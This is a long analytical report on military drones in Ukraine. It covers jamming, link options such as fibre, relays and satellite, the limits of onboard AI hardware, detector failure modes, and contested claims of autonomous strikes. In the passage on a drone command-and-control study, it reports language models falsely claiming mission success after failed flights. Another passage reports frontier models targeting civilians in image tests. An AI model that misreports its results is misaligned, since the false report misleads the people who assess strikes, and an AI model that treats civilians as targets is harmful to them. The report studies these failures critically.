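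A jammer near the target is much closer to the drone's receiver than to the pilot's, so it may block commands to the drone while video still reaches the pilot. The pilot can then watch the attack but can't call it off, which means that live video at a command post doesn't prove that anyone there has control.

Russia has spread jammers along the whole front. *Meatgrinder*, another RUSI study (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), reported that in the spring of 2023 Russia had about one major system for every 10 kilometres, usually some 7 kilometres behind the front line. Ukrainian forces also believed that every Russian infantry platoon had at least one smaller anti-drone system. Watling's later study found that jamming can make radio-controlled FPV drones unusable in an area.

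Jamming can also stop an army from flying its own drones in the area. Jajcay's team sometimes went hours without flying because Ukrainian jammers were on. Ukrainian infantry carried portable jammers and switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was.

### Too many drones for the airwaves

Even without jamming, a network can carry only a limited amount of video. Bala and colleagues' drone sent moderately sharp video, which needs about 6.5 megabits a second. Their 4G connection could upload 16.3 megabits a second, enough for two such drones. One Starlink connection would not have done much better, since its median upload speed in the United States was 16.91 megabits a second in Ookla speed tests cited by Telecompetitor.

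FPV teams face a simpler form of the same limit. Their cheap analogue radios share a few frequencies, and Jajcay reports that as many as a dozen teams could be competing for them in busy sectors. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free channel. If two drones flew on the same channel, their signals interfered and usually at least one crashed. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) also lists competition for radio spectrum among the main obstacles to operating millions of civilian drones.

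Commands need far less capacity than video, so a crowded network tends to lose the video first. Engineers can compress the video further or have the drone send only a label and a still image. This keeps more drones in contact but gives the operator less information for checking the label. Sending one operator the video from 100 drones, at 6.5 megabits a second each, would take 650 megabits a second, and no operator could watch it all. An orchestrator that lets one person command a large group will probably have to decide which drones' video that person sees.

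### What the loss figures count

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights. In 43 per cent of them, the drone reached the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. Unannounced Ukrainian jamming ended about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones ended at least 3 per cent more. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but its charge did not explode. The remaining flights, roughly 10 per cent, failed for other reasons, including dead batteries, pilots who missed and signals lost behind trees.

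These figures come from one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors, and they could overstate or understate the effect of jamming. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights when jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. The figures also leave out missions that the team refused because of weather, technical faults or interference. Jajcay puts the success rate at 20 to 30 per cent when those missions are counted, which implies that about a third to a half of the requested missions never took off, some of them because of jamming.

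A more famous number is 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost each month, which news reports credit to RUSI. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributes all of these losses to Russian electronic warfare and anti-drone weapons. In the original report, *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds wrote more cautiously that Russian interference with navigation "is contributing to" a loss rate of approximately 10,000 a month, and they did not say what share of the losses jamming caused. Their footnote cites interviews with three sources. They were also writing about interference with satellite navigation, which tells a drone where it is. A drone can lose satellite navigation while its link to the pilot still works.

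The number also doesn't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many drones Ukraine flew in the spring of 2023. Drone use has grown enormously since then. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a report from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives an estimate of 10,000 drones used every day. The 2023 figure is therefore a poor guide to losses now.

Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports losses of Russia's long-range Shahed drones and decoys to Ukrainian electronic warfare in late 2024, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shaheds of that period mostly flew to coordinates loaded before launch, with no pilot steering them, so the widely reported 45 per cent mainly reflects how well Ukraine disrupted their navigation and can't be compared with Jajcay's 31 per cent.

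### Keeping the link

Armies have five main ways to keep a pilot connected to the drone. The ranges and costs below are rough because they depend on the equipment and the terrain.

| Link | Range | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | About 10 km with a common length of cable | About twice that of a similar radio drone | The cable snags, and the drone can't circle freely |
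| Relay drone | Tens of kilometres if the relay stays high | A second drone, and often a second crew | Losing the relay cuts off every drone that uses it |
| Mesh network | Grows as drones join | A more capable radio on every drone | Each extra hop adds delay and uses capacity |
| Mobile network | A few kilometres from a mast | Low where masts already exist | The masts' owner or government can switch them off |
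| Satellite | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | A terminal costing hundreds of dollars, plus a subscription | Blocked views, large antennas and network outages |

A relay drone hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and passes signals on. By the horizon formula, a relay at 100 metres can reach a drone flying at 2 metres from 47 kilometres away, compared with 19 kilometres for the antenna on the ground. The relay also helps against jamming because it is closer to the attack drone than the pilot is. If it hovers 2 kilometres from the attack drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's advantage at equal power falls from 100 times to 4. Watling reports that Ukrainian units use reconnaissance drones as relays and also use bomber drones to put other relays in place. But the enemy can jam the relay or shoot it down, and its battery limits how long it can stay in the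 air.

In a mesh network, every drone can relay messages for the others, so messages can take another route when one drone is lost. But relaying reduces the network's capacity. If all the radios share one channel, a message that makes three hops occupies the channel three times. A channel of 16.3 megabits a second would then deliver about 5.4, too little for even one of the video streams that Bala and colleagues measured. Drones also move, so the network must keep finding new routes. Butler and colleagues estimate that coordination over such shifting, intermittent connections will take three to five years of research, even in peaceful civilian airspace.

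Mobile networks are quick and cheap where coverage is good. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues report about 15 base stations per square kilometre in central Copenhagen, while each operator had one within 2 kilometres of the study's forest route. Coverage at a front line is likely to resemble that in the forest, and shelling also destroys masts and cuts their power. Coverage may be excellent deep inside enemy territory, but the enemy controls the network there.

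Satellite links are not blocked by the horizon as ground links are, and they are harder to jam because the antenna points at the sky while the jammer is usually on the ground. According to Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*, an essay on a personal blog, some Ukrainian drones that can also resupply infantry usually carry Starlink terminals for this reason. Small attack drones have less room for a terminal. The Starlink antenna in the Copenhagen tests measured 51 by 30 centimetres, while Jajcay's FPV drones were 18 to 30 centimetres along each side. Smaller terminals exist, but they still add weight, use power and raise the price of a drone that will fly only once.

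Buildings also block the view of the sky. In the streets of Copenhagen, Starlink and OneWeb each failed between about 12 and 21 per cent of the time. Using both together cut the failure rate to about 2 per cent, close to the rate expected if they fail independently (0.12 × 0.21 ≈ 0.025). A second link can therefore protect human control much better than one alone, but not when the same cause blocks both, such as when a drone flies into a cellar and loses every satellite.

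### When the network itself goes down

Satellite links also fail without jamming. Speedify (2026), which sells software for combining internet connections, monitored 5,806 Starlink users for two weeks in September and October 2026 and found their connections down 3.2 per cent of the time, or about 46 minutes a day. Speedify profits when people worry about outages, and its customers may have worse connections than most, but short interruptions are still common enough that a crew has to plan for them.

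Larger outages happen less often but affect many more drones. On 24 February 2022, as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's European satellite network without damaging the satellite. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The company blamed its internal software, and Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the outage had reached the entire front. Telecompetitor reported that PCMag had suggested work to raise Starlink's speeds may have caused an outage that year.

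Data centres can also fail. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services for much of the day. A similar outage could stop staff from searching for new targets, and a drone that relied on a distant model to recognize objects would lose that help in flight. A pilot steering by direct radio would not be affected. A fault in a shared network or data centre can affect every unit that depends on it at once, whereas jamming usually affects one stretch of the front.

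### A cable instead of autonomy

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The video and commands travel through the cable as light, so radio jamming has no effect and teams don't have to compete for frequencies. The pilot also keeps the picture when the drone descends behind trees or buildings that would block a radio signal. If the cable holds, the pilot can see the target and steer away until the last fraction of a second. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours for a vehicle while a person watches through its camera.

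Jamming makes radio unreliable, but an army can respond by replacing the radio link with a cable, which leaves the decision with the pilot. Autonomy is therefore one of several answers to jamming over the distances at which most FPV drones fight. Watling found that most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. This counts against a common argument for autonomous weapons. Goncharuk (2025), who runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, writes in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that without a dependable data link or satellite navigation, "the only option" is enough onboard intelligence for the machine to manage alone.

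The extra cost of a cable may be smaller than it looks. Jajcay puts the material for a radio-controlled flight at about $500, and a drone with 10 kilometres of cable at roughly twice the price of a similar radio model. With 43 per cent of flights succeeding, each successful radio strike cost his team about $1,160 in material. If a cable had prevented the jamming and interference that made 37 per cent of flights fail, and those flights had then succeeded as often as the others, the success rate would have been 68 per cent. Each success would then have cost about $1,470, or roughly a quarter more. Snagged cables would raise that figure. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of flying some missions that the team had to refuse but that a cable would have allowed.

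A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can tangle its own line if it doubles back or circles a target, and the pilot loses control if the line is lost. Jajcay did not fly fibre-optic drones himself, but several pilots told him that they resisted using them. He also found that the cable was chronically scarce in Ukraine. Watling warns that the enemy can still locate and attack the pilots, and that as pilots move back to stay alive, their drones reach less far beyond the front.

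A cable also protects only part of human control. It gives the pilot a current picture and the power to stop, but it can't correct a false intelligence report about who is inside a building. A drone on a cable still needs a pilot, so Goncharuk's case for autonomy is stronger where pilots are scarce. One member of a Ukrainian drone unit told him that basic training takes at least three months. His case is strongest for long flights over sea or enemy territory, where a cable can't be used.

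## What can the computer on the drone decide?

On a long flight over enemy territory, where a cable can't reach and jamming may cut the radio, the drone's computer has to take over from the pilot. Manufacturers and journalists often call this "AI guidance", a phrase that covers four abilities: navigating without satellites, recognising a kind of object, following an object that a person has chosen, and choosing the object. Only the last is target selection, although recognising and following objects can become target selection too.

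### Four abilities behind "AI guidance"

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can estimate its position by adding up the accelerations its sensors have measured since its last known position. A constant error in measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. A camera can correct the estimate by matching the ground below to stored satellite pictures. Steckler notes that this works best from high altitude, since low-flying FPV drones have no comparable library of pictures, and that it works poorly in bad visibility or where the surroundings change quickly. Navigation of this kind only takes the drone to a place, so if the drone strikes coordinates that a person supplied, that person selected the target, even if the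 drone misses.

The computer uses a detector for recognition, the same kind of vision model that draws boxes around possible targets in Maven. The detector gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. If the box appears on a pilot's screen, the pilot can reject it. But if the crew loads a rule before launch to attack the first truck that scores above 80 per cent, the same detector helps select the target. An inspector who examined only the vision model could not tell which way the drone used it.

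The computer needs much less knowledge of the world to follow an object. The pilot marks something in the picture, and a tracker finds the same pattern in each new picture and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. The tracker doesn't need a label for the object, so it would follow a bus as readily as a tank. The pilot has selected the target, and the drone can continue toward it if the link fails. But if the object disappears from view, such as when a truck passes behind a house and a similar truck comes out, the tracker may follow the wrong one, changing the target without anyone deciding to. Designers can make the drone break off when it loses the object or let it search for the best match, which gives the computer some of the power to select the target.

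A drone chooses its own target when it picks one object from several candidates and no person has singled that object out. People can restrict the choice by area, time and category, but they don't know which object the drone will hit. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* attributes this ability to Russia's V2U drone. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target with the help of a map drawn by a person.

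American weapons have had target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades, as Steckler points out, and the main change is in price and scale. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, provides AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. That would add 60 per cent to the $500 of material that Jajcay's team used on each radio-controlled flight.

Progress on the four abilities has been uneven. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a civilian test in which an AI model had to use a small drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, which designs tests for AI agents, split the job into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It compared 15 models with programs that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. The models did best at detecting and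 following and worst at mapping and locating. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, followed a person more closely than the staff's program did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had mapped as a doorway.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the test, according to Bloj (2026) in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*. The drones flew slowly on one office floor with few people, so the result is little evidence of how the models would perform on a battlefield. But the models worked largely by writing and testing software, so a model far too big to run on a drone could still improve what the drone does alone by writing its programs before the flight.

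### What fits on board

*Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why the AI that breaks records in laboratories is often missing from machines in the field. The fastest processors draw more power than a small drone's battery can sustain. They also need cooling, circuit boards and other packaging, which can make a chip ten times heavier.

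Suppose a drone uses 200 watts to hover and can stay up for 20 minutes. Adding a 15-watt computer would cut that to just under 19 minutes. A 700-watt data-centre processor would cut it to about four and a half, even if it weighed nothing. Extra weight also shortens the flight. The power needed to hover rises with mass to the power of 1.5, so making the drone 10 per cent heavier increases its power use by about 15 per cent. A drone on a one-way attack can tolerate a shorter flight, since 10 kilometres at 30 metres a second takes less than six minutes. Its designers may worry more about the price of a computer that every attack destroys, and about carrying less explosive to make room for it.

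Memory sets another limit. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that it acquires in training, and the computer must hold them all while the model runs:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 10 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 10 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 gigabytes of memory for them, and one with 100 billion needs 50. At 16 bits, a common precision in data centres, the same models would need 20 and 200 gigabytes. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts the memory they need by three quarters, but Miller and Lohn warn that rounding can also make a model perform worse. The model also needs working memory for pictures, instructions and intermediate results, and the drone's other software needs memory too.

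Parts of Miller and Lohn's paper are now out of date. In 2023, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, with about 7 billion parameters, could fill the memory of many types of data-centre processor, and a model with 175 billion had to be spread over 16 processors. Stored at 4 bits each, the small LLaMA model's parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes, and companies now run somewhat larger models on vehicles. Even in 2023, Miller and Lohn found that Google's translation models for phones performed about as well as those in its data centres.

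Object detection lost more accuracy when it moved to a small computer. Mean average precision scores a detector out of 100, based on how many objects it finds, how many false boxes it draws and how well its boxes fit. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, a popular detector. The largest scored about 57 but needed a processor that was too big and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest was a twenty-fifth of the size, needed a sixtieth of the calculations and could run on a low-power chip, but it scored 38.7, about a third lower. The gap seems to have persisted. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that the best detectors for edge devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

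### Why the better model may be too slow

If a drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second, its computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers one metre in that time. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of research on drones that race without pilots, puts the time for perceiving, planning and acting at tens of milliseconds. A small detector can keep up because it passes each picture through its network once, with a fixed number of calculations. If it misplaces a truck in one picture, it can try to locate it again in the next, 33 milliseconds later.

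A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each token the computer normally has to read all the model's parameters from memory. If the memory can deliver 100 gigabytes a second, a 5-gigabyte model can produce at most 20 tokens a second and a 50-gigabyte model only two. A short answer of 20 tokens therefore takes at least one second with the smaller model and ten with the larger, and in ten seconds a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres. Models that reason step by step may produce thousands of tokens before they answer. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

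Larger models add delay, but they can handle harder problems. *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing* (2025) describes five tests in which language models had to understand and change a simple map with three obstacles, plan a route and turn it into commands for a drone. Models with more than 70 billion parameters passed all five. No detector could do this, because detectors output only boxes and labels. A general-purpose model might also connect a red cross on a roof and stretchers by the door with an order not to attack hospitals.

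Engineers try to get both speed and understanding from a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written instruction and directly produces commands for the machine (Uncrewed Systems, *Swarm control*). *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for drones that works at two rates, so that guidance does not wait for a fuller interpretation of the scene. In an attack, however, the drone could reach its target before that interpretation is finished. If the slower process takes two seconds to find that people are standing beside the truck, the drone has flown another 60 metres. The process can protect those people only if it starts early enough and can stop the attack.

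Starting early is difficult because distant objects take up so little of the picture. If a camera has a 60-degree view and takes pictures 640 pixels wide, a car 3 metres long covers about three pixels at 500 metres. At 50 metres it covers about 33, but by then the drone is less than two seconds from impact. A sharper camera helps, but doubling the resolution in both directions gives the computer four times as many pixels to process. A zoom lens gives more detail without more pixels, but it shows less of what surrounds the car.

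### When could a frontier model fit?

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the British research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most direct attempt to estimate when drones will be able to carry powerful models. It covers places where an enemy can block or degrade access to the internet and the cloud. The researchers compared the capabilities and processing speed of current models with what human drone operators can do, and the models' computing needs with the size, weight and power that different drones can spare. They also projected current trends in model efficiency to estimate when a model as capable as today's frontier models would need little enough memory to fit on board.

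GovAI found that no current model matches a human operator. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large general-purpose models can make decisions that depend on context, but their reliability in varying conditions is unproven, and they are too slow for many tasks in fast flight. GovAI still expects militaries to field less dependable systems, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops.

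GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before systems as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, provided that current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. A modest change in the pace of progress could move that date by years. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters. It would need 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. To fit into 16 gigabytes, a model with the same ability would have to be about 31 times smaller, or roughly five halvings. That would take one year if the size halved every two and a half months, and three years if it halved every seven.

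The forecast covers only when a drone could carry such a model. GovAI stresses that models must also get better at flying tasks and respond faster to be useful in combat. By the time today's best model fits on a drone, data centres will probably run a better one, so commanders will still have a reason to use the link when it works. GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive drones and in systems that use outside computers. It advises the American military to keep training many pilots for the foreseeable future. The leading AI companies may also refuse to supply their models for use at the edge, even if the hardware there can run them.

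Experiments with much smaller models support the warning that a model that fits on a drone's computer may not work there. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports tests of small language models on questions about drone missions. The best of four models built to choose between options answered 77.65 per cent correctly, more than any text-generating model in the comparison. On a computer of the kind a drone could carry, three of the four never answered a question. Each failed for a different reason, none of which could have been predicted from the model's size. In a separate comparison, the same model file ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower on that computer than on a Mac and produced some different answers. A military that approved a model after tests on office computers would not know exactly how it would behave in the air.

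Larger models have problems that extra memory would not fix. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones in which 22 language models commanded drones. The models had no clock, so they could not keep track of a mission's timing. When a flight failed, the model reported success about half the time. The researchers conclude that the software around a language model should treat it as "an untrustworthy commander" and keep its own record of what the drone has done. After a false report of success, the staff who assess a strike might cross off a target that is still there, or never learn that the drone hit something else.

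### A large model in command of small ones

One way around these limits is to have a large model make the plan and smaller ones carry it out. Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, demonstrated such a system, called Fury, with real vehicles and explosives. A person entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters turned it into tasks for models with around 10 billion, according to TechSpot. A ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released its drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. One drone flew into the truck and detonated its charge, while another watched from above and produced a report, according to NextGen Defense's account of the company's footage.

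The small models ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. At 4-bit precision, each would need about 5 gigabytes, although Scout AI has not said what precision it used. The large model would need at least 50 gigabytes at that precision, so a bigger computer elsewhere would suit it better. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, writes that the large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer at the site with no outside connection. Public accounts don't establish which option Scout AI used that day. The choice affects control and how much the AI depends on the link, because vehicles that lose contact with the large model would have to continue on their last instructions or rely on the small models' decisions.

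The human role is clearer at the start of the mission than at the end. According to Scout AI's press release (2026), Fury drew up a plan and submitted it to the commander for approval before carrying it out. When one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps while, in the company's words, "keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision". TechSpot reports that the strike went ahead "without real-time human intervention". The accounts are consistent if a person approved the plan and then watched without having to approve the detonation, an arrangement usually called "on the loop".

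Scout AI later described the event more boldly, calling it a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission" in a funding announcement carried by Intelligence Community News. Whether the machines selected the target depends on the wording of the order and the plan. If the commander described one particular truck and where to find it, a person had selected the target and the machines had to locate it. If the order had been to destroy any enemy vehicle in the area, the machines would have selected the target.

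One successful demonstration, organised by the company that sells the system, can't show how often the system would hit the wrong truck. Scout AI itself estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who supports the military use of AI, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

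### How recognition fails

A detector's test score applies to pictures like those in the test. The best detector that Miller and Lohn found in 2023 scored about 65 on the most popular benchmark. They also cite an experiment in which the performance of object-recognition models fell by 40 to 45 per cent on pictures that better reflected the real world. Those pictures showed everyday objects that nobody was trying to hide. Miller and Lohn concluded that the open-source detectors of the time were not dependable enough for automatic targeting, even with extra training. Detectors have improved since, but Steckler reports that progress on the kind traditionally used on drones has generally levelled off on leading benchmarks.

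Rain, dust and smoke hide edges and colours in the drone's picture, and snow can cover the outline of a vehicle. Engineers can train a detector on examples of each, but Butler and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely cause extreme weather, sensor failures or deliberate attacks during a flight to collect data. Simulated pictures can fill part of the gap, though they may leave out the fault that appears in a real flight. More training can also create new errors. Steckler describes how engineers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, and the cars then swerved so violently that they crashed more often.

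An enemy will also try to make the detector fail. In one American test, Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A person would notice a walking box at once, but the detector had learned only what people usually look like and could not infer that someone was inside. Steckler reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat. Camouflage makes the drone miss real targets, and decoys make it waste its explosive charge on fake ones. The more dangerous error for civilians is that the detector mistakes something they own or use for a target.

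Civilian objects are a particular problem because there are so many kinds. A detector has a fixed list of labels, and if the list doesn't include combine harvesters, the detector may ignore one or give it the nearest label. The confidence score can be high even when the label is wrong. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that these ships are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because there are too few pictures to train on. Military training data may also have too few pictures of the farm machines, minibuses and market stalls in a region where an army has never fought.

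General-purpose models can recognise many more kinds of object, but that doesn't make them safe for choosing targets. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked such models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and the models often targeted civilians. Better recognition alone would not prevent this error, because a model may correctly recognise a person and still treat them as a target.

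Even a detector with a low error rate can pick mostly civilian objects when they greatly outnumber military ones. In an area with 5 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks will mark, on average, 4.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. More than two-thirds of the vehicles it marks are civilian. If smoke lowers the share of tanks found to 60 per cent and raises the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks to 3 per cent, the detector will mark, on average, 3 tanks and 30 civilian vehicles.

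These invented figures show why the same detector can be acceptable as an aid to a pilot but dangerous when it chooses targets alone. A pilot with a clear picture can discard most of the false matches, but a computer that attacks the best match has no such check. To estimate the risk, the crew needs to know how many civilian vehicles are in the area as well as the detector's test score. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 drones carry a detector that mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a rocket launcher, sending more drones won't average out the error.

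## What have drones done without a link in combat and in trials?

Most drones known to have struck without a working link flew without one only for the last seconds, after a pilot had picked the target. Reports of drones that picked their own targets are much rarer, and nearly all come from people who make such drones or from the army under attack.

### A pilot marks the target and the drone finishes

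CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers events up to December 2024, describes how pilots usually use VGI-9. Manufacturers told CSIS that it was one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone to the target area by live video. If jamming weakens the signal, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. Once the target comes into view, the pilot confirms it by eye and locks the system onto a point in the picture. The drone then steers itself to that point, and the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

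The pilot can lock on to the target before the drone enters the jamming. According to CSIS, the portable Russian jammers that protect single positions reach 200 to 300 metres, and recognition software works in combat at an average distance of one kilometre. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds and a kilometre in 33, so a human usually makes the last decision between a few seconds and half a minute before impact.

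Russia uses the same arrangement on a large scale in the Molniya, a cheap winged drone built from foam and plywood. All its mass-produced versions can keep following a target the operator has locked onto if the signal fails. CSIS's study of Russian drones reports about 2,200 launches of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By January 2026, both armies had drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

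Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a drone guided itself, even on the final approach. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, has reported that the Lancet hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that they doubted the Lancet had guided itself, because its path in the video looked as if a pilot was steering. A Lancet operator has said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. Both accounts could be true of different strikes.

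People did most of the final steering even on long flights into Russia, where autonomy should be most useful. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It could fly parts of its route alone, but CSIS found that the final approach was mainly manual. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how crews kept contact at that distance. One operator said he usually receives a 15- to 20-page plan, written by people he does not know, that describes the target and the mission minute by minute.

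### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The main evidence that onboard guidance works is a claim, from CSIS's interviews in Ukraine, that it raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that these figures were correct. It cites no dataset, number of flights or period, and companies that make the equipment have an interest in reporting a large improvement.

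CSIS compared drones that a pilot flies by hand all the way with drones that guide themselves at the end of the flight. It does not say whether the two groups attacked similar targets in similar places with equally skilled pilots. Other rates for manual flight vary widely, including those Jakub Jajcay recorded with his FPV team in the Donbas.

| Flights | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, in the main comparison | 10–20% | Agreement among CSIS's interviewees |
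| Manual, most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators' statements to CSIS |
| Manual, highly skilled operators | 30–50% | Front-line operators' statements to CSIS |
| Manual, Jajcay's team, drones that took off | 43% | The team's own statistics |
| Manual, Jajcay's team, counting refused missions | 20–30% | Jajcay's estimate |
| With onboard guidance | 70–80% | Agreement among CSIS's interviewees |

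The size of the improvement depends on the manual success rate used as the baseline. CSIS says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. From a baseline of 10 per cent, success would be seven to eight times more likely. Compared with a skilled operator who succeeds half the time, it would be only 1.4 to 1.6 times more likely.

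The success rate also depends on when the counting starts. Suppose 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and three-quarters of those hit. A manufacturer could truthfully report a 75 per cent success rate after lock-on, while the unit that launched the drones would count about 38 hits from 100 launches. CSIS also writes that units often need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits a rate counted from launch. But that estimate appears to come from the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the rate.

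Jajcay's records give another reason for caution, because about 10 of every 53 drones that reached the right target failed to explode. Even if guidance had brought every drone to its target, only about 81 per cent would have succeeded with charges that unreliable. To reach 70 to 80 per cent by Jajcay's standard, Ukrainian units would have needed almost perfect guidance or much better charges. They may also have used a looser standard, since CSIS says they expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", which is usually close enough to hit a tank but may not destroy it.

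Onboard guidance very probably helps, since it removes failures that happen when a pilot loses the signal near the target, but how much it helps is uncertain. The figures are for targets that a pilot had already chosen, so they don't measure how well a drone would choose for itself.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a report headed "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time", according to an Oxford Internet Institute item of the same title (2026), which attributes the news to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. He is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London.

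Kokhanovskyy says Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters in a one-time test two years earlier. SOFX places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua, the drones followed a programmed route of 3 to 5 kilometres for about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware.

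If this account is accurate, people chose the area and the time but left the drones to select whom to kill. With no connection, the last human decision would have come at launch, at least ten minutes before the first attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says instead that the drones cut their communications link, which suggests that someone could have recalled them for part of the flight.

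The claim relies on Kokhanovskyy's account. Kyiv has not confirmed it and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy heads a drone company, so he benefits when people believe Ukrainian drones can do this. Secondary reports disagree about whose drones were used. AVBrief describes them as his, while *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says the test did not involve his current company. The date is also unclear. SOFX writes that the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the well-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar.

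Even if the flight took place as he described, the result is weak evidence of what the drones did. Crews who arrived later could see bodies and a damaged truck, but in a heavily contested area other weapons might have killed the soldiers and damaged the truck. Without video, nobody could know whether the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender when they were hit. Three victims would account for perhaps three of the ten drones, and the published accounts do not cover what happened to the others.

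Better evidence that Ukraine is testing such weapons comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. He told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. The interview appears in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, and NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* dates it to 31 July 2026. Fedorov may also have had an interest, because he listed an AI weapon under test in Ukraine among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

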